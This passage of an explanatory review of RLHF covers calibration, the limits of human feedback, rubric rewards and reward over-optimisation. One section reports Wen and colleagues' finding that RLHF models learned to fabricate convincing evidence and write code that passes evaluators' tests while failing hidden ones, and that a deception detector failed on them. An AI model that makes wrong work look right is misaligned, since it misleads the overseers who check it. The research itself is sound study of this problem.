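Answer A is still right only 70% of the time. The objective doesn't reward the model for matching its probabilities to how often its answers are right, and a rater who sees a single answer can't tell whether the model gave it a probability of 70% or 95%. The same thing happens if the reward comes from an answer key, because the model gets the most reward by giving the most likely answer every time.

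The GPT-4 result is limited evidence about RLHF. OpenAI compared the model only before and after all of its post-training, so SFT may have contributed. The curves also measure the model's internal probabilities, which most users never see. Users read phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", which may be better or worse calibrated than those probabilities.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

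The most direct study of models seeming right is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Earlier studies of misleading models had mostly instructed or trained them to mislead. Wen and colleagues tested whether models would mislead people when nobody intended it. They trained models on imperfect rewards of the sort developers use, then asked people to check the answers.

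In the first task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset in which several people with no time limit had established the right answers. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human answers and arguments, then applied PPO using two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question and the other on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena.

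The second task was programming. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a dataset with an average of 34 tests per problem. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every test. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task. In a pilot, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

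In the final evaluation, people judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each output. The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming evaluators were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests.

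| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases, but a developer relying on these evaluators would have seen a clear improvement each time. With the task-specific reward, people judging the RLHF model did worse than a coin flip. The last row counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't affected by any change RLHF made to which questions the model could answer.

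Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible or lazy evaluators could explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup. The programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's code (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. On the reading task, people used their full three minutes for both models.

Evaluators' comments suggest why they missed the errors. Both models in the reading task invented evidence, but the RLHF model's inventions were relevant and sounded authoritative. On a question about open-access publishing, it produced statistics that persuaded one evaluator to agree with it. The model before RLHF sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error, while the RLHF model's arguments stayed consistent.

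The RLHF model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests instead. The programs often passed all of these tests. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test its evaluator ran but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The evaluators' tests were new to the RLHF model, but training on two easy tests had evidently taught it to write programs that pass similar ones.

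A detector based on a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it on a secret cue. On the RLHF programming model, the same method did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that a detector's success on models deliberately trained to mislead is not good evidence that it will work on models that became misleading by accident.

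### How far the result extends

The models were small, the tasks were hard, and the evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of around 5,000 tokens. People with more time, or tools to help them search, would probably have caught more errors. But chatbot users often spend less time than this, as do the voters whose preferences were used to train one of the reward models.

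The reading model may also have had little chance to become more accurate. Llama 2 can process only about 4,000 tokens at once, fewer than the average passage contains. The study's description of the training data also lists the question and the options, but not the passage, as the model's input. Some of the model's arguments quote the passage, so the model may have seen part of it. If a model can't read the whole passage, improving the argument is easier than improving the answer. The experiment would then show what RLHF does when a model can't become more accurate, which is true of some real questions but not all.

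The programming experiment used a weak automatic check as its training reward rather than human feedback, so the result is as much a warning about carelessly designed verifiable rewards as about RLHF. But that two-test reward closely matched people's verdicts, which is reason to think a reward model trained on those verdicts would have had a similar effect.

A control experiment provides the best evidence that the reward was at fault. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, and people evaluated the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People still accepted somewhat more wrong answers than before training, but the increase was much smaller than with the original reward. On the reading task, the arguments became less persuasive, because nothing had rewarded the model for persuading, and evaluators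 more often said they were unsure. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make errors more convincing. It did with the original reward because answers that only looked correct were rewarded as if they were correct.

### Paying for accuracy and admitted doubt

The bonuses Wen and colleagues offered the programmers who served as evaluators show how easily a reward can encourage overconfidence. An evaluator who claimed certainty earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. Claiming 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and admitting to being unsure earned $2. An evaluator who was guessing, with a 50% chance of being right, could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for admitting to being unsure. The researchers chose these amounts to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence levels as real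 probabilities.

Most tests treat language models in a similar way. A correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing never costs anything. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a main reason models still make things up after post-training. Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when

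p > k / (1 + k).

Suppose a model gains one point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one, and scores zero for abstaining. It should answer when it is more than 50% sure if k is 1, and more than 75% sure if k is 3. A model that is 60% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering when k is 1, and lose 0.6 when k is 3. The penalty sets how much doubt is acceptable, which a comparison between two answers does not.

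Developers can also reward models for stating their confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models give an answer along with a probability that it was right. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and that 1 or 0. A model that is right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.21 if it says 70%, but 0.30 if it claims certainty, so it gets more reward for stating its confidence accurately. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse. Adding the penalty improved calibration substantially without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the models had not trained on.

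Those rewards need an answer key, and most requests to a chatbot don't have one. For longer answers, a program can instead split the text into separate claims and check each against documents. But a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that are true can score well by making fewer and safer claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore added rewards for detail and relevance in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). Their model made fewer false claims while giving more detailed answers, and judges found it no less helpful.

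Human raters can also reward answers that express doubt, but they see only how humble an answer sounds, not whether the model has any reason for doubt. This may be why InstructGPT hedged even when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

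## Complex training signals: teaching qualities that no formula defines

A rater can tell a humble answer from an arrogant one without being able to define humility. AWS claims that RLHF can turn such judgements into a training signal for qualities that no formula captures. The argument assumes that people can recognise a quality they can't define, that their judgements are consistent enough for a model to learn from, and that the reward model learns the quality itself rather than something that tends to accompany it, as length does with good answers. The evidence is strongest for the first assumption and weakest for the third.

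### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train robots for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where it is hard to write a reward in terms of the robot's sensors. In their best-known demonstration, a person compared pairs of clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and judged which looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. By then it had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). With 800 comparisons, the team taught another simulated robot to move forward on one leg.

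A formula can also teach a backflip, though. The team spent two hours writing a reward for backward rotation, with extra credit for things like height. A robot trained on it learned to backflip, but the team thought the result was much less elegant. Comparisons were quicker than writing a reward, and they may have captured an elegance that the formula missed. The researchers gave the feedback for these demonstrations themselves.

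Atari games allow a stricter test because each one has a score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a game and made about 5,500 comparisons, typically in three to five seconds each. The agent had no access to the score. For reference, the team trained some agents on the score itself and others on comparisons made by a program that always picked the clip with more points.

The agent never got past the first level of Qbert with human feedback, but with the program's answers it eventually played about as well as an agent trained on the score. Short clips of Qbert can be confusing, so people may have been unable to recognise good play. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even training on the program's answers never matched training on the score, which suggests a limit of learning from comparisons rather than human error.

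In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. A different algorithm trained on the score did about as well as human feedback. There was a similar result with a simulated four-legged robot, where the team had asked people to favour clips in which it stood upright. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run.

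People can also recognise only what they can see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved the problem. This fix was simple because someone had noticed what the robot was doing, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had no such help.

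### What 73% agreement means

Ouyang and colleagues report that pairs of the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Pairs from the second group, who produced none of the data, agreed on 77.3%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Carelessness among contractors is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time when comparing summaries in the earlier study.

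Disagreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Its accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher reward to the answer the rater chose, so when a rater makes an unusual choice, a model that predicts the usual one is marked wrong. With 72.4% accuracy on the raters who supplied their training data, InstructGPT's reward models predicted choices about as well as another rater would have.

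Whether that is close to the best possible depends on where the disagreement lies. Suppose that on every pair of answers, each rater has the same chance q of choosing the more popular one. Two raters agree if both choose it or neither does:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 72.6% then means that q, the chance that a rater picks the more popular answer, is about 0.84. A perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular answer, would match 84% of individual choices, and InstructGPT's reward models fell well short of that. Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect reward model would also score about 73%, because no model could beat chance on the evenly split pairs. In that case InstructGPT's reward models were nearly perfect. The published figures are consistent with both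 cases. Both cases also assume that raters differ only by chance. If their tastes differ, a model that accounted for each rater's tastes could do better.

Errors that lean in one direction are more serious than random disagreement, because more data only teaches the model to repeat them.

### People who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings don't express any preference. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and that the wording and order of questions influence their answers.

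To see whether this happens in AI training data, they examined two public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. They looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

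In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real preference, as with a routine greeting, which gives them nothing to judge. They attribute another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. When a chatbot stayed neutral on whether Kanye is a good role model, one rater scored the reply 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

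Wording affected ratings even for dangerous requests. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for essentially the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These swings do not appear to be random, so averaging over many raters may not cancel them. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may come from the scale. A person who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so people with extreme views tend to score as more consistent than those who use the middle of the scale.

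These results apply less directly to ordinary RLHF, which usually relies on comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Inconsistency is likely to be worst in judgements about values, which are also among the hardest to replace with a formula.

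### Experts with different standards

Using experts doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. They used written descriptions of every score and attended a 90-minute session to align their standards.

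Reliability was poor on all eight criteria. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. It was highest for active listening, at 0.30, and only 0.09 for boundaries, or how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. It was 0.27 for all the ratings pooled. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations and suicide, where ratings typically differed from the answer's average by 0.6 points, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

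Interviews showed why the psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries. One gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of them a score of 2. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are easy to state and apply consistently, but the psychiatrists disagreed about which one was right.

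More experts would produce a steadier average. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Averaging the ratings of about eight psychiatrists would raise reliability from 0.27 to 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent. But Jafari and colleagues object that the average may not match any psychiatrist's judgement. A model trained on it would learn a compromise between clinical philosophies, and nobody would have chosen that compromise.

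Comparisons would remove some of this disagreement, because a strict rater who marks every answer two points lower still ranks them in the same order. They wouldn't help with a rater who gives nearly every answer the same mark. A study of three psychiatrists is too small to show how common such disagreements are, but it does show that training and shared instructions may not produce a single standard for a reward model to learn.

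### Mood and appeal in music

Even consistent judgements may teach a reward model the wrong thing. AWS gives the mood of a piece of music as an example of a quality that RLHF can teach. The closest large test is *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), which started with MusicLM, a Google model that generates music from a text description. Users of a public website typed a description, heard two 20-second clips, and could award a trophy to the one they liked better. The site gave no instructions about what to listen for. This produced 300,000 comparisons.

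The reward model predicted 60% of held-out choices, where guessing would get 50%. That is low, but team members who judged 156 of the pairs themselves also matched the users' choices only 60% of the time. Musical preferences vary far more than preferences between summaries.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train one version of MusicLM on this reward model. They trained another on two narrower rewards, one for how well the music matched the description and one that predicted human ratings of sound quality. Experienced listeners compared the models' music for 101 new descriptions. Leaving out ties, listeners preferred the version trained on users' choices to the original 74% of the time, and preferred the version trained on the narrower rewards to the original 83% of the time. The two versions did about equally well against each other.

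The best model was trained first on the narrower rewards and then on users' choices. It beat the model trained only on those rewards 66% of the time, so users' choices contained useful information that the rewards didn't capture. Sound quality accounts for part of the improvement, since training on users' choices also slightly raised the predicted quality score.

To find out what users had responded to, the team varied the reward model's inputs. Limiting the audio to three to five seconds, enough to judge sound quality, cut the model's accuracy from 60% to 56%. Removing the text description made almost no difference. Users chose the clip that better matched the description 51.6% of the time and the clip with better sound quality 53.3% of the time. Cideron and colleagues conclude that users also cared about "musicality", or general pleasantness. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*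 (2025) similarly treats the unexplained part of users' choices as evidence of how subjective musical taste is. But musicality here is only a name for whatever the measures of text match and sound quality left out, which could include a liking for certain genres or instruments.

The study therefore supports the idea that human choices can teach a model to make music people like, but it doesn't show that the model learned to convey mood. Nobody rated the clips for mood, and the reward model could work without the descriptions, where any request for a mood would appear. Training on users' choices even made the music match its descriptions slightly less well. To teach a model mood and show that it had learned, researchers would need mood labels, as AWS proposes, and a test of whether listeners hear the mood they asked for.

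### Which caption is funnier

Humour has much better data. Each week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, readers send in thousands of captions, and other readers rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) collects eight years of these results, with over 250 million ratings of more than 2.2 million captions.

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the dataset to test whether a model could learn readers' taste. They showed GPT-4o a description of a cartoon and two captions, one that readers had ranked highly and one ranked lower, and asked which was funnier. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,580 such pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 others. Five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors, took a similar test on 50 of those cartoons.

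| Judge | Top 10 against ranks 1,000–1,009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on readers' preferences | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with explanations of the jokes | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the contest's creator and a former cartoon editor of the magazine. The fine-tuned model scored slightly below him and slightly above the average expert, but 50 cartoons are too few to tell whether these small differences are real. Prompting did better in some of the study's smaller experiments, reaching 76%, so the gain from fine-tuning may be smaller than it appears in the table.

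This is good evidence that a model can learn to recognise a quality nobody can define. Telling the model to judge like a lawyer, a literature student or Mankoff himself had little effect, but giving it examples of readers' choices helped a lot. The model learned the taste of people who vote in this contest, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test it on other kinds of humour.

Writing funny captions proved harder. Zhang and colleagues trained models to write them using SFT, DPO and RLHF, but RLHF helped little. The reward model was still useful for picking the better captions from a batch, so it had evidently learned something about humour that reinforcement learning did not transfer to the caption-writing model. This is a worse result than on Reddit summaries, where Swamy and colleagues found that training a model on its own scored answers worked well. The best general models of 2024 also wrote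 captions that were less funny than those of the top human contestants.

Humour may be impossible to define completely, but a partial theory of it can still help a model produce it. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) describes a later method in which a model plays several roles and builds captions around conflicting scripts, or clashing ways of understanding a scene. Twelve people rated its captions for the *New Yorker* cartoons 3.51 out of 5 on average, between "moderately funny" and "funny". The best of six other methods averaged 3.11.

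### Translations that sound natural

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer and colleagues trained translation models on five-star ratings that eBay customers had given to translated product titles. The ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement. Training on customers' behaviour in a search task worked better, even though nobody had intended that behaviour as a judgement of the translation.

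In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, published the same year, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler got better results from more careful raters. Ratings of 800 translations were enough to train a reward model and improve a translation system by more than one point on the 100-point BLEU scale. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version, which doesn't show whether the translation sounds natural. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, the researchers found that scores were easier to learn from than comparisons, once they had adjusted for how strict each rater was.

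Choshen and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020). They gave every translation the same reward, whether it was good or bad, and BLEU rose about as much as with a real reward. When every sampled output gets a reward of 1, simple reinforcement learning makes each of them more likely. The outputs that were already most likely are sampled most often, so they become more likely still, which can raise the score by itself. Methods that subtract the average reward first, like the one used for OLMo, avoid this. The real reward in the experiment was an automatic score, not human ratings, but the result shows why a gain after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward.

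Preference training has since become common in translation, though the preferences often don't come directly from people. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) describes ALMA-R, a model trained on pairs of better and worse translations with a method similar to DPO. Automatic quality models chose the pairs from translations by a person, GPT-4 and an earlier version of the model. On standard tests, ALMA-R matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of translation competitions. Human judgement still played an indirect part, because the quality models had learned from human ratings. But the quality models' scores combine accuracy with fluency, so they can't show whether the training made translations sound more natural, as AWS claims.

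### Good writing without the usual clues

The most direct test of what reward models learn comes from creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese across eight genres. People preferred one text in each pair, but the two were similar in length, correctness and factual accuracy. A reward model that relied on those features could not tell which text people preferred.

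Standard reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than chance. Language models acting as judges did little better, at 53.9%. Individual models' scores varied widely by genre, from 18.2% to 81.8%, and larger models had no consistent advantage. These reward models do much better on ordinary tests, which suggests that on those tests they mostly detect errors and other objective differences.

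Creative quality may still be learnable. A reward model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% accuracy. The standard models were also general-purpose and had not trained on preferences between equally competent stories. GPT-4o was similarly poor at ranking captions that had placed close together in the contest, and training on readers' choices improved it by only about nine points. A general reward model probably learns little about style or originality if most of its training comparisons can be settled by spotting a mistake.

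### Writing the criteria down

Since 2025, many developers have tried a different source of rewards for open-ended tasks. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model check which ones an answer meets. The reward is usually a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how much that criterion counts. Suppose a rubric for mental health answers gives 3 points for suggesting professional help, 2 for not claiming to be therapy, and 1 for reminding the user that they are talking to an AI. An answer that does everything but give the reminder earns 5/6, or 0.83. If the reminder is worth 5 points instead, the same answer earns 0.5. The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries would then become an explicit choice of weight, whereas a reward model trained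 on their averaged ratings would hide it.

Gunjal and colleagues tested this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A language model wrote a separate rubric for each training question in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. Training on these rubrics produced HealthBench scores up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on a single overall score from a language model. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations graded against criteria written by physicians, so it may favour models trained with rubrics. The study compared rubrics with another form of AI feedback, so it doesn't show that they work better than human preferences.

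In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues turned each instruction into a checklist and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on how well its answers satisfied the items. Of the methods they tried, including training on existing reward models, only checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. The gains included 6 points on a test of following detailed instructions and 3 points in win rate on a set of difficult chat prompts. Checklists suit detailed instructions especially well because most of what the user wants is already in the prompt.

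Rubrics are harder to write for qualities like humour. A judge applying a criterion such as "the ending is surprising" must still recognise surprise, so the rubric only splits one judgement into several. Detailed descriptions may not make judges agree either, as the psychiatrists' ratings showed. Specific criteria, such as whether the answer reminds the user that they are talking to an AI, are much easier to apply but cover only part of what makes an answer good.

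The caption experiments allow a rough comparison between explaining a quality and learning it from examples. A humour expert judged more than 85% of OpenAI's o1-preview's explanations of the captions' jokes to be good. But with those explanations and five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o ranked the easier pairs correctly only 67% to 76% of the time. Fine-tuning it on readers' choices without the explanations raised its accuracy to 79.4%, and adding the explanations raised that by three percentage points.

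## What happens when the learned reward is optimised harder

A reward model estimates what people would prefer, and some of its estimates are too high. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or merely overrated. As training continues, more of the rise in score comes from overrated answers, which limits how much RLHF can achieve with a given reward model.

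In the mildest case, an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Half the apparent gain is error, but quality still rises with the score. Experiments show a worse pattern, in which quality eventually falls as the score keeps rising.

### A model in place of the raters

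Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model, using best-of-n or PPO, and checked the gold reward along the way. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

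Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a reflects how much optimisation helps, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors undo the benefit.

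For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. These values of a and b are illustrative and don't come from the experiments.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these constants, the first 16 samples bring 90% of the possible gain, and it would take millions of samples to lose all of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

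Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model than best-of-n can, because each step builds on the last, while best-of-n always samples from the starting model. It also needs a larger d for the same gain or loss, so d is not a fair way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues found more similar results when they compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

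Larger reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. More comparisons helped too, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 of them. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same ones made no difference.

The gold reward at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had little effect beyond stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

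### Why quality falls

Simple random errors would slow the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This happened in Kim and Seo's experiment with a length-only reward.

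The gold reward is correct by definition, whereas real raters make mistakes. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, and treating their approval as the gold standard would have hidden those errors. Over-optimisation with human feedback can therefore be worse than these curves suggest. The small reward models may also have shared some of the gold model's errors, since all of them came from the GPT-3 family.

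One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gain, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation lessened over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after the third.

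### What extra computing power buys

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to see where in RLHF extra computing power improves results. They used GLM models with 9 billion, 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters. They trained their reward models on preferences between chat answers and on right-or-wrong labels in mathematics and code, so the study covers more than human feedback.

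The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% on five tests of reasoning and knowledge after SFT. PPO then raised its average to:

| Reward model | 4 answers sampled per prompt | 16 answers sampled per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| 32B | 53.5% | 53.6% |

A reward model more than three times larger added 1.2 points with four answers per prompt and 0.6 with sixteen. On a test of general chat, the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one learned more of the noise in the preference data. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models at different scales, similarly found that larger models predicted preferences better on tests with objective answers, but not on subjective ones.

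As the model trained on more prompts, its reward rose steadily, but its test scores improved early and then flattened. Larger language models gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain in reasoning was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter language model and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

Adding data for the reward model worked better, especially new questions instead of more answers to the same ones. But the reward model's improvements did not fully carry over to the language model. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers raised scores far more than training the language model against it did.

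Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining, where more data and larger models bring considerable and predictable improvements. They suggest that errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the training methods may be the cause. The smaller gains of larger models are weaker evidence of poor scaling, because those models start with higher scores and have less room to improve. The OLMo results suggest that the learned reward is the main problem, since longer training with verifiable rewards kept improving performance.

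### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed and σ is the spread in quality among answers. The remaining term, p, is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit, so allowing a larger K is no use without more data.

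The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. It appears here because learning from comparisons resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further improvement requires a much rarer draw. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds a little less than the one before. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.42, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 raises it by 0.37.

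To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Each small reward model's best gain followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten settings, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but did not train any language model on the rewards or involve human participants.

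The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, measured by K, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since K in best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, doubling the comparisons justifies at most about twice as many samples per prompt.

### When a better judge is a worse teacher

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied story writing, where no program can check the result. They had language models choose the better story in each pair written by the model they were training, and updated that model with DPO after each batch. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes.

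Larger judges helped considerably more than in Hou and colleagues' study. A 4-billion-parameter language model reached its highest gold rating with a 14-billion-parameter judge, the largest tested among those that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the language model reached a higher peak gold rating with a judge that did not.

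This may partly reflect the choice of gold judge, which also gave immediate verdicts and came from the same model family. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from training with immediate verdicts 42 times, which is close to chance. Comparing two versions of the same reasoning judge avoids the difference in format. The version saved partway through its training agreed with the gold judge less often than the finished version (79.2% against 82.3% of the time), but was a better source of rewards. The gold judge still assessed the training results in both this comparison and the one between formats.

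Over-optimisation appeared here too. A 4-billion-parameter language model trained with the reasoning judge of the same size peaked at a gold rating of 803 and ended at 501. One trained with an off-the-shelf judge ended at 542. Larger language models peaked sooner with the reasoning judge, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues found that size hardly affected when quality peaked, but they measured distance from the starting model instead of training steps, so the results may not conflict.

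The stories also became more alike. In one of the most successful runs, 94% of the stories sampled at the model's peak opened with the same line.

### Why answers become alike

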